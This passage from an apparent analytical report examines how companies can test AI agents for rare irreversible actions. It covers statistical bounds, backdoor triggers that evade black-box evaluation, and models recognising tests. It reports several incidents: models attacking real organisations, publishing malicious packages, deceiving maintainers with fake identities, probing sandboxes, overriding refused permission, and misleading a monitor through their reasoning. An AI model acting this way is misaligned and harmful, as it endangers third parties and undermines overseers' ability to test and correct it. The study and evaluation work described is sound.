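If the agent purges a protected volume with probability p in each run, its chance of a clean record over n independent runs has the same form as its chance of surviving n steps without permanent failure:

(1 − p)^n.

An agent that destroys a database in 1 of every 10,000 runs (p = 0.0001) has about a 90.5 per cent chance of passing a test of 1,000 runs (n = 1,000).

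The company can turn a clean record into an upper bound on p by finding the purge rate at which an agent would have a 5 per cent chance of passing all n runs. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. An agent with a higher purge rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing, and in this sense n clean runs bound p at about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

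| Clean runs | Highest purge rate still plausible | Purges this rate would cause in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 58 million | 5 in 100 million | 0.05 |

The last row is calculated backwards from a 95 per cent chance of no purge in a million uses. This requires (1 − p)^1,000,000 to be at least 0.95, so p can be at most about 5.1 in 100 million. Dividing 3 by this limit gives about 58 million clean runs. The ratio is the same at any scale, so the test must be about 58 times as long as the deployment it covers. A run here means a whole job, such as a month of work on the replica, because the commands within a job depend on each other.

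The 95 per cent is how often the method would catch a bad agent, not the probability that this agent is safe, which also depends on what the company believed before testing. If the company initially treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after n clean runs the chance that the next N uses are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). After a million clean runs, the chance of another million is only about one half, and raising it to 95 per cent takes about 19 million clean runs. This is fewer than 58 million because the calculation averages over the possible values of p instead of using the highest plausible one. A prior that favoured safe agents would lower the number further.

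Testers can easily overstate the number of independent runs. Suppose the company writes 100 scenarios and runs each 100 times. If the agent's mistake depends on the scenario and not on luck, the 10,000 runs count as only 100 independent trials, and the bound is about 3 in 100.

Retraining an agent to repair it also resets its count of clean runs to zero. Retesting until some version passes weakens the evidence further. A version with a purge rate at the bound passes 5 per cent of the time, so if engineers try 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent.

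Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, apply the same calculation to robots and self-driving vehicles. They draw starting situations at random, run each one forward in a simulator and look for a region of situations that the system never leaves for a dangerous one. They call a region almost safe if, after dividing it into small cells, the chance that a cell's centre leads out of the region is at most ε. With confidence 1 − β, this takes

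N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

clean runs, or 2,995 for ε = 0.001 and β = 0.05. The starting situations must be independent draws, and the system's policy must stay the same throughout.

Weng and colleagues consider absolute safety of little practical value and accept a small set of exceptions. That is reasonable for an operator who wants a low accident rate, but if the concern is an irreversible action, those exceptions may contain all of the risk.

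### The argument from aircraft software

Reliability engineers studied this problem long before anyone tested language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems whose probability of failure must be no more than 10^−7 to 10^−9 during missions of one to ten hours. They concluded that standard statistical methods require impractical amounts of testing. For a target of 10^−9 per hour, the rule above requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

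An AI company can accumulate test hours faster by running many copies of an agent at once. A million copies would accumulate three billion hours in about four months, but the company would still have to pay for all those hours and give each copy independent, realistic work.

Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to avoid this much testing. The first is to use reliability growth models, which predict a program's current reliability from the failures found so far and the repairs that followed. They found that these models still require excessive testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one version may still work when another fails. This works best if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify that assumption at such low failure rates.

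The same difficulty arises if the company has a second AI model approve every purge. If each model makes a fatal mistake in one case out of 10,000, and the mistakes are independent, both will fail together in one case out of 100 million. If they make the same mistakes, the joint rate could be as high as one in 10,000. The second model can reduce the risk, but to confirm the lower rate directly, the company would need about 300 million trials of the pair without a joint failure.

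*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) observes that software in the most critical roles usually lacks a rigorous demonstration of reliability. Their later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), recalls that the original work responded to requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify are relatively modest.

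According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but another part of the standard states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### When the danger is rarer in tests than in use

This section has so far assumed that dangerous situations are as common in tests as in use. Suppose instead that the agent misreads the log lines of one backup program and purges the only copy whenever it sees them. The program appears in one test run in 100,000, but in half of all deployments.

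This is a trigger of the kind studied in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, which also calculates how badly an evaluator must misjudge the risk in some cases. The calculation uses four quantities:

- ε is the probability that a test query contains the trigger.
- δ is the probability that a query in deployment contains it.
- L is the difference in expected loss between queries with and without the trigger, where losses run from 0 to 1.
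- m is the number of test queries.

The evaluator must estimate the system's risk, meaning its average loss in deployment. The proof uses Le Cam's two-point method, which reduces estimation to telling two systems apart. One system is safe, and the other behaves identically except when the trigger appears, so their risks differ by at least δL. If the evaluator's estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks, the error is at least δL/2.

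Now let a fair coin choose the system, and let d be the total variation distance between the test records of the two. Even the best possible guesser picks the wrong system with probability (1 − d)/2. Multiplying this by δL/2 gives an average error of at least (δL/4)(1 − d). The records can differ only if a trigger turns up, and m independent queries all miss it with probability at least (1 − ε)^m, so 1 − d is at least this large. For at least one of the two systems, the expected error is therefore at least

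(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

In the example, ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.5 and L = 1. After 10,000 test queries, the error is at least 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11.

The proof understates the evaluator's minimum error by a factor of two. The possible risks are 0 and 0.5. On average, reporting one of these values is at least as accurate as reporting anything in between, and picking the wrong one gives an error of 0.5. This raises the bound to about 0.23. An evaluator who ran no tests and always reported 0.25 would be wrong by 0.25, so 10,000 tests reduce the error by at most about 0.02.

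The paper also considers how many queries it takes to meet a trigger. The average is 1/ε, and ln(1/η)/ε queries are enough to meet at least one trigger with probability 1 − η. For ε = 0.001 and a 95 per cent chance, that gives 2,996 queries. The theorem is worded as if this many were required, but the proof shows only that they are sufficient, because it replaces (1 − ε)^m with the slightly larger e^(−mε). The exact minimum is 2,995, which matches Weng and colleagues' formula. For the backup program, the company would need about 300,000 queries.

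An evaluator can also choose each question in the light of earlier answers, as a good red-teamer does. The paper constructs a worst case in which this does not help. A random rule decides which queries are triggers, so that every query has probability ε of being one, and the answers to earlier queries carry no information about the next. Each new query is then like a fresh lottery ticket, however carefully the evaluator chose it. The chance that any of the m tickets wins is at most mε, and if none does, the record is exactly what a safe system would have produced. The resulting bound on the error is

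(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound contains ε instead of δ because the random rule scatters triggers evenly over all queries, so on average they are as common in deployment as in the test. With the same numbers as before, the error is at least 0.00000225. That is small, but the unsafe system's average risk is also only 0.00001, which would still mean about ten purges in a million uses.

The proof of the adaptive bound also assumes that deployment is spread over many more situations than the evaluator can try. If only ten situations could arise and the evaluator knew them all, ten queries would show whether the system takes the irreversible action in any of them. Faults in real systems may also follow a pattern, such as a tendency to purge when disks are full, which a skilled evaluator can use to choose queries. The paper states that its worst cases do not show that typical trained models behave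 this way.

It also shows that, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, someone with a secret key could trigger unsafe behaviour in deployment that any evaluator with feasible computing power and only outside access would have a negligible chance of detecting beforehand.

### Searching for failures

A company that cannot carry out 58 million runs can search for a failure directly, an approach Weng and colleagues call falsification. Testers generate scenarios that are biased towards danger, sometimes by training a program to cause the failure. If the agent purges a protected volume even once, that refutes the claim that it never does.

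An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret because it does not produce a rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others by looking at the wrong kind of input or settling on a local optimum. To count an unsuccessful search as evidence of safety, the company has to assume that the search would probably have found a dangerous fault if there was one. It can partly check this assumption by planting faults and counting how many the search finds, although real faults may be better hidden.

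Importance sampling also focuses on dangerous situations, but it lets the evaluator estimate how often the action would occur in deployment. Suppose the disk fills up with nobody on call in one deployment out of 10,000, and the agent purges the only copy in 1 per cent of these crises and never otherwise. Its overall purge rate is then one in a million, so ordinary testing would take about a million runs to produce one purge. If every run starts in a crisis, it takes about 100. The evaluator then divides the purge rate in crises by 10,000 to get the overall rate.

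After 300 clean crisis runs, the company could bound the contribution of crises to the overall purge rate at about one in a million. It would have learned nothing about the other 9,999 of every 10,000 deployments, and bounding their purge rate at one in a million would still take three million clean runs. Weng and colleagues likewise note that a biased sample must include some obviously safe, normal cases for the estimate to remain unbiased. The smaller number of tests is therefore enough only if the company already knows which situations are dangerous and how common they are.

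Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to a different source of rare events, the randomness in a language model's choice of words. Because a model chooses its words partly at random, it may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. They put 313 harmful requests to each of five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

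To estimate such rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sample answers from this version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the unsafe version of a data agent purges in one run out of ten, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to produce each of those runs. The original then purges at a rate of 0.1 × 0.0001, or one in 100,000. In their experiments, they matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

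This method assumes that the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Mixing in some of the original model's behaviour guarantees this, but a finite sample may still miss a kind of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so it goes beyond a behavioural test. It depends on another model to classify answers as harmful.

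Each estimate applies to only one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to defeat any safeguards, and the estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was zero for a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, but 14 per cent for one of the question's 25 rewordings. A data agent's purge rate after one log may be an equally poor guide to its rate after a slightly different log.

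### Forecasting from small probabilities

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, use this variation between inputs to make forecasts. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in a million may never produce a bad answer in testing, but that probability is still useful for forecasting. If the highest elicitation probabilities rise as a small test is expanded, an evaluator can try to project the increase to the scale of deployment.

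For each query with elicitation probability P, Jones and colleagues calculate a score, −log(−log P), which rises as P rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives conditions under which, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score increases. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

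Suppose the company calculates its agent's purge probability after each of 1,000 simulated logs. This probability is at least 10^−6 for the most dangerous log in a hundred and at least 10^−5 for the most dangerous in a thousand. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, and under the straight-line rule it shrinks by the same factor of 5/6 with each further tenfold increase in the number of logs. The company would therefore forecast, without having seen a purge, that the most dangerous log in a million has an exponent of about 2.9, which is a purge probability of about 0.13 per cent.

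Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation per query instead of thousands of sampled responses. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the most effective query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would be to elicit the harmful output.

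The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The main method came within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts came within a factor of ten.

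Underestimates, the more dangerous mistake for an irreversible action, made up 34 per cent of the forecasts, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. A developer could use forecasts this accurate to decide which problems to investigate first, but a company that needs a purge rate below one in a million cannot rely on a forecast that may be wrong by a factor of 50 or more.

The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ. It also assumes that the trend continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this for deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test. They expect the trend to hold for much larger deployments, which were too expensive to simulate.

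A forecast for a data agent also relies on the assumption that danger increases gradually. If an agent becomes slightly more likely to purge data as disks fill up, an evaluator can extrapolate from the small probabilities measured in tests. But if it purges only when a particular line appears in the log, the tests may show no such pattern. The highest scores among the tested logs would then reflect ordinary noise, and the forecast would miss the fault.

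Angell and colleagues extend this work by replacing the probability of one fixed sentence with their estimate of the probability of any harmful answer. They used 30 per cent of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70 per cent, and report that the predictions were reliable. This test is much easier than the one in the 2025 paper. The 70 per cent group was little more than twice the size of the 30 per cent group, and because the split was random, almost every request in the larger group had a rewording in the smaller one.

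*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures in stages, using only a model's inputs and outputs. The failures studied are ones that waste computing power, such as answers of 20,000 tokens or more. A program sends the model 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. It then generates 900 variations whose answers are at least as long as the shortest of those 100, and repeats the process with the new set. Each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, so it multiplies the estimate by 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one setting, 33.5 per cent of answers were long enough to count as failures after three stages, which gives a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only about one such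 failure.

Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with direct sampling in four cases and found agreement in each, but they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. The probabilities also apply only to their artificial prompts, which a formula assembles from the vocabulary of a chosen language model. When they changed that model, the estimated probability that Nemotron Nano 9B would give an overlong answer fell from 54.5 per cent to 0.93 per cent. They therefore warn against treating these probabilities as rates in deployment.

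A staged search also needs a scale that ranks some safe runs as closer to failure than others. Answer length is one such scale, but a purge either happens or doesn't. The company could make a scale, for example by scoring a run higher if the agent looks up the purge command, and higher still if it drafts the command without sending it. This would help only if runs that end in a purge tend to develop from runs like these.

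## How irreversible actions are tested without letting them happen

To count purges, or even near-purges, the company needs a test in which the agent can purge something. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, draws on an article by Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell in *Science* (2024) to explain why this is difficult. A test with real consequences could cause the harm that the evaluator wants to prevent. If the test has no consequences, the agent may recognise it as a test and behave well until it is deployed. Cohen and colleagues discuss agents that plan over long periods better than people do, and argue that regulators should not let developers build dangerously capable ones.

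### Stopping at the point of commitment

The dilemma can be avoided because a test without consequences can look exactly like deployment until the agent has acted. The company can replace the purge tool with one that records the command and ends the run. The volume survives, and the run ends before the agent could notice that nothing was deleted. The replica has to match production only until the agent issues the command, by the earlier argument about coinciding observation streams. If the harm comes from a single command, the recording tool removes the danger, and the agent can recognise the test only from what it observes before issuing that command.

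The recording tool can reveal to the agent that it is being tested. A careful agent might first try the purge tool on a scratch file to check that it works. If the tool only records commands, the scratch file will still be there afterwards, which would not happen in production. If the run instead ends at the first purge of any kind, the evaluator never sees what the agent would have done next. The tool therefore has to carry out harmless purges and intercept only harmful ones, so someone must decide in advance which purges are harmful.

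### Harms with no single fatal command

Sometimes a test has no obvious command to intercept. Suppose the company keeps its backups for 30 days, and the agent saves space by cutting that period by one day each week. After 30 weeks there are no backups left, although no single change looked alarming. The point of commitment is also unclear. If staff usually take 20 days to notice a corrupted file, then from week 11 the backups no longer go back far enough to recover it. To catch this, the company would have to run the replica for months and make it respond realistically to every change.

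Osogami proposes a regulation to address harm from long sequences of actions. Developers can identify and exclude single actions that are harmful in normal circumstances, and a combination of a few actions may still carry little risk, but nobody can be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions is safe. In its simplest form, the rule lets an agent take T consecutive steps without supervision if sequences of up to T − 1 steps are already known to carry very low risk.

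Raising the step limit gradually keeps each new trial close to what people have already seen, but even a small increase can make a loss possible. If a loss first becomes possible at step 1,000, the operator who raises the limit from 999 to 1,000 is running a dangerous test.

Osogami's rule depends only on actions because the state of an open-ended environment is hard to define or observe. But the harm from purging volume 7 depends on the state. A recording tool has the same limitation. If the replica does not specify whether a second copy exists, the evaluator cannot tell whether a recorded purge would have been a disaster.

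A replica can also leave out the circumstances that would lead a model to take an action. In 2026, one of Anthropic's models attacked a real company during a test because the company had the same name as a fictional one. Few designers would think to include such a coincidence in a replica.

### What current tests count as failure

*Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models in simulations that ended when the model chose a catastrophic action, such as a nuclear strike, or after 30 rounds if it never did. There were four scenarios: a country seeking dominance through war, a country resisting invasion, a laboratory seeking international recognition and a laboratory fighting a pandemic with genetic technology. The tested model chose from a fixed menu that contained exactly one catastrophic action, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, described the results of each action.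 The tested model had the authority to take the catastrophic action but could ask a superior for permission, which the superior always refused.

Xu and colleagues ran each model 100 times in each scenario, for a total of 4,800 runs. They ran more than 9,600 further simulations to test whether agents that had taken the catastrophic action would lie about it. Most models took the catastrophic action, at rates of 13 to 99 per cent, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did in the war scenarios. Nearly 72 per cent of these decisions came within the first ten rounds. Some agents went ahead after asking for permission and being refused.

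These models are now old, and the scenarios were designed to put them under pressure. Each action had a 75 per cent chance of turning out badly, and the agent could not fully achieve its task without compromising on harmlessness or honesty. The rates therefore describe choices in a crisis and don't measure how often an agent would make such choices in use. Giving the agent a menu of actions also affects the results, because the menu includes a catastrophic option that the agent might never have thought of and excludes any harmful action that the experimenters didn't think of.

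More recent tests give agents simulated tools instead of a menu. Anthropic described three such tests in September 2026 and has made them a standard part of its checks before release. An automated auditor, which is also a language model, plays the surrounding computer systems and people. Each test has its own definition of failure:

- In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent must find a hidden piece of data, but the only solution lies outside the permitted scope. It fails if it takes at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.
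- In a set of programming tasks, the agent cannot finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it is meant to work. It fails if it makes a concrete attempt to cross.
- The last test is a simplified version of an attack in July 2026, when models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The agent fails if it attacks a simulated Hugging Face.

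The results for six of Anthropic's Claude models show how much the failure rate depends on the test:

| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag test | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attack on the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
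| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 performed worse than its other production models in all the replications, but in its figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of its capture-the-flag runs. Anthropic warns that the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour.

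OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also looked safer in some tests than in others. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* says OpenAI reported that Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time. But OpenAI's system card for Astra, which describes the model's testing, includes independent evaluations in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated supply-chain attacks against people who maintain open-source software. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by tampering with software they rely on.

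Both results can be correct, because tests can differ in what a model has the opportunity to do and in which acts count as failures. But a company that saw only OpenAI's figure of zero would not have known that Astra attempted such attacks in other tests.

### Tests that turned out to be live

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) disclosed that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag tests, in which models search for hidden data. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the internet open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner had noticed. None of the prompts limited where the models could look for the data.

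Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a model attacked a real organisation. The review missed a fourth incident, a single run in January, which Anthropic found in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity.

The four incidents had different outcomes. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked the real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and in one of them it downloaded users' data and deleted a user account. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI removed it within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. An internal research model broke into systems belonging to unrelated third parties. An early version of Opus 4.6 gained control of a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

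Whether the deletion was irreversible depends on whether the company had a backup. A backup cannot undo the disclosure of private data.

The following month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a similar case in its *Incident Report*. AISI had tested seven models on two simulated networks in a total of 122 runs. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, whereas the earlier case involved a test that was supposed to be closed but was accidentally open.

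In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the attempt failed only because people were vigilant.

Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3 per cent). These runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. An evaluator can reset a replica between runs but not the internet, so one agent's failure can make the next agent's more likely.

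### Mistaking the real world for a test

Anthropic at first said that its incidents happened largely because the models mistakenly believed everything they could reach was part of the exercise, and that this was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The LessWrong post *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* argued that the models' failure to realise they had strayed from the intended exercise was itself evidence of misalignment. By September, Anthropic had moved towards this view, describing the models' reasoning as biased and their behaviour as reckless. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written.

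Mythos 5's written reasoning mostly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and they judged that 79 per cent of the evidence probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet after only 1 per cent of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence to see whether Mythos 5 would act differently. Adding stronger signs that the target was real, just before the model committed to publishing the package, raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still acted outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent of replays, about the same share as without those signs. A single line stating that the host was on the public internet always stopped it from publishing the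 package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of replays it then looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic questioned the model at different points in the run, it said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real and 75 per cent of the time that it was authorised to access the system. In replays, it acted against the target about 69 per cent of the time, and still about 67 per cent of the time when given further evidence that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23 per cent, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

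The internal research model ran its own checks and wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but it usually assumed that the machines it found were part of the exercise. It had tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

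The evidence from AISI's incident is less clear. The institute's technical report, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), leaves it uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people, and AISI describes its findings so far as mixed. The model appears to have mistaken the real software project for part of its task.

The dilemma concerns an agent that recognises a test and behaves well. In several of these cases, the agent instead mistook reality for a test and behaved badly. The tests were therefore dangerous, as the dilemma implies, but they still did not clearly show what the agents would do if they knew the consequences were real.

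This mistake also affects how evaluators should interpret simulated tests. In every run of Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag test in which a model did severe harm, its reasoning described some or all of the environment as fake. Mythos 5 described the whole environment as fake in 76 per cent of its severe-harm runs. In the rest, it treated the infrastructure as real but dismissed the people it encountered as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after describing the environment as a simulation. The environment was in fact simulated, but evaluators could safely disregard these failures only if the models never mistook a real environment for a simulation.

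Suppose the data agent purges a protected volume in 30 per cent of the jobs where it believes the volume is a replica, and never otherwise. If it mistakes a production volume for a replica in one job out of 10,000, it will destroy real data in 0.3 × 0.0001 of jobs, or three in 100,000. A simulated test can estimate the 30 per cent, but the company would need other evidence for the one in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the agent acts on its stated belief, which the replays of Mythos 5 give reason to doubt. The company would not need either figure if the agent refused to purge protected volumes even when it believed they were replicas.

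### What failures and clean runs establish

One failure is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. AISI's incident showed that a model can take sustained, deceptive action against real people without being told to, at least in that configuration, but not how often this would happen elsewhere. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous activity), and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the permitted scope. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

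A failure in simulation is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model will issue such commands in an artificial world. Messages supposedly from people may read as if a language model wrote them, which would give the model good reason to think nobody could be hurt.

A clean result is more useful if the evaluator can show that the test can detect the failure. None of the eight production models that Anthropic tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its reward did so in 38 per cent of runs. The test therefore allowed the attack, and a model with this fault would probably have revealed it. The comparison gives less reassurance about a model that would attack only in circumstances the test did not include. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of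 simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as what followed.

Tests can also look clean because failures went unnoticed. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. How reassuring this is depends on what share of attacks the scan would catch. If a scan catches only half of all failures, 3,000 apparently clean runs put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 2 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

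The agent's explanations can mislead the reviewer. Anthropic gave the record of the Mythos 5 incident to one of its monitors, which uses another language model to look for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions, their results and the user's messages, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

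Evaluators can also use the records of live incidents to test newer models. They cut a record off just before the harmful action and sample the model's next step without executing it. The record contains real observations, so evaluators don't need to build a replica. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every sample taken from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, but went ahead in nearly every sample from the point where the internal research model turned against its neighbours' systems. Each result applies to only one history, and another model took the earlier actions in that history, so Opus 5 might never have reached either point on its own.

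The timing of an instruction also matters. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when Anthropic reminded it, immediately before a harmful action, which systems were in scope, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three steps earlier. An agent that obeys a rule in a short test may therefore break the same rule later in a long job.

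## Whether current systems can tell tests from real use

Mythos 5 attacked real systems while describing them as a simulation, and Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for part of an exercise. These were single incidents, but other researchers have measured across many situations how well AI systems tell tests from real use, and whether telling them apart changes how they behave.

Whether a system can recognise a test and whether it behaves differently in one are questions that need separate evidence. A system may recognise a test and still act as it would have otherwise, in which case the test result stands. It may also behave differently in tests without recognising them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of self-copying computer programs that researchers bred by artificial evolution. The researchers wanted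 to avoid fast copying, so they checked the copying rate in particular episodes. The programs evolved to copy themselves slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others.

Researchers measure whether a system can tell that it is being tested in three ways. They ask it, they read the reasoning it writes before it acts, or they change the signs of a test, or the system's internal response to those signs, and observe how it behaves.

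### Asking the system

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study in which Needham and colleagues showed transcripts to nine language models and asked whether each one came from a test. The 1,000 transcripts were split equally between tests and real use, and between ordinary chats and agents working with software tools. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on the agents' transcripts. The best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77 on the chats. Human reviewers scored 0.81 on the chats and 0.996 on the agents' transcripts.

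These models are now old, but the result depended as much on the tests as on the models. The models recognised tests from their formatting and synthetic web pages, and some named the benchmark that a transcript came from. A human who looked carefully could nearly always spot an agent's test too. An evaluator who wants to hide a test from the data agent could therefore start by asking colleagues to tell the replica's logs from real ones.

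Asking a model whether it is being tested gives it a clue that it is. Some models reasoned that anybody who asks this is probably running a test, and all of them guessed "test" more often than the transcripts justified. A model that answers correctly might never have raised the matter on its own, and one with a reason to hide what it knows could give a false answer.

Someone who reads a whole transcript also sees clues that appeared only after the agent had committed to the purge. High scores for recognising tests from complete transcripts therefore do not show that the agent could have recognised the test before committing, and they give no evidence of whether it would have acted on that knowledge.

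### Reading its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so evaluators can count how often that reasoning mentions a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, recalls that an early model mentioned one in perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of cases. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 called out its evaluators for testing it, or refused to answer, about 13 per cent of the time, much more often than its predecessors.

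Chinese models have also become better at recognising tests. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months these models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models. Claude 4.5 Opus scored almost 80 per cent. Percentages from different laboratories are not comparable, because they depend on how obvious each test was, but each comparison found more awareness in the newer models. Neo Research's founder fears that such models could pass safety tests and then behave differently in use. The increase is evidence that the models recognise tests more often, but not that they behave differently as a result.

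Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the most recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

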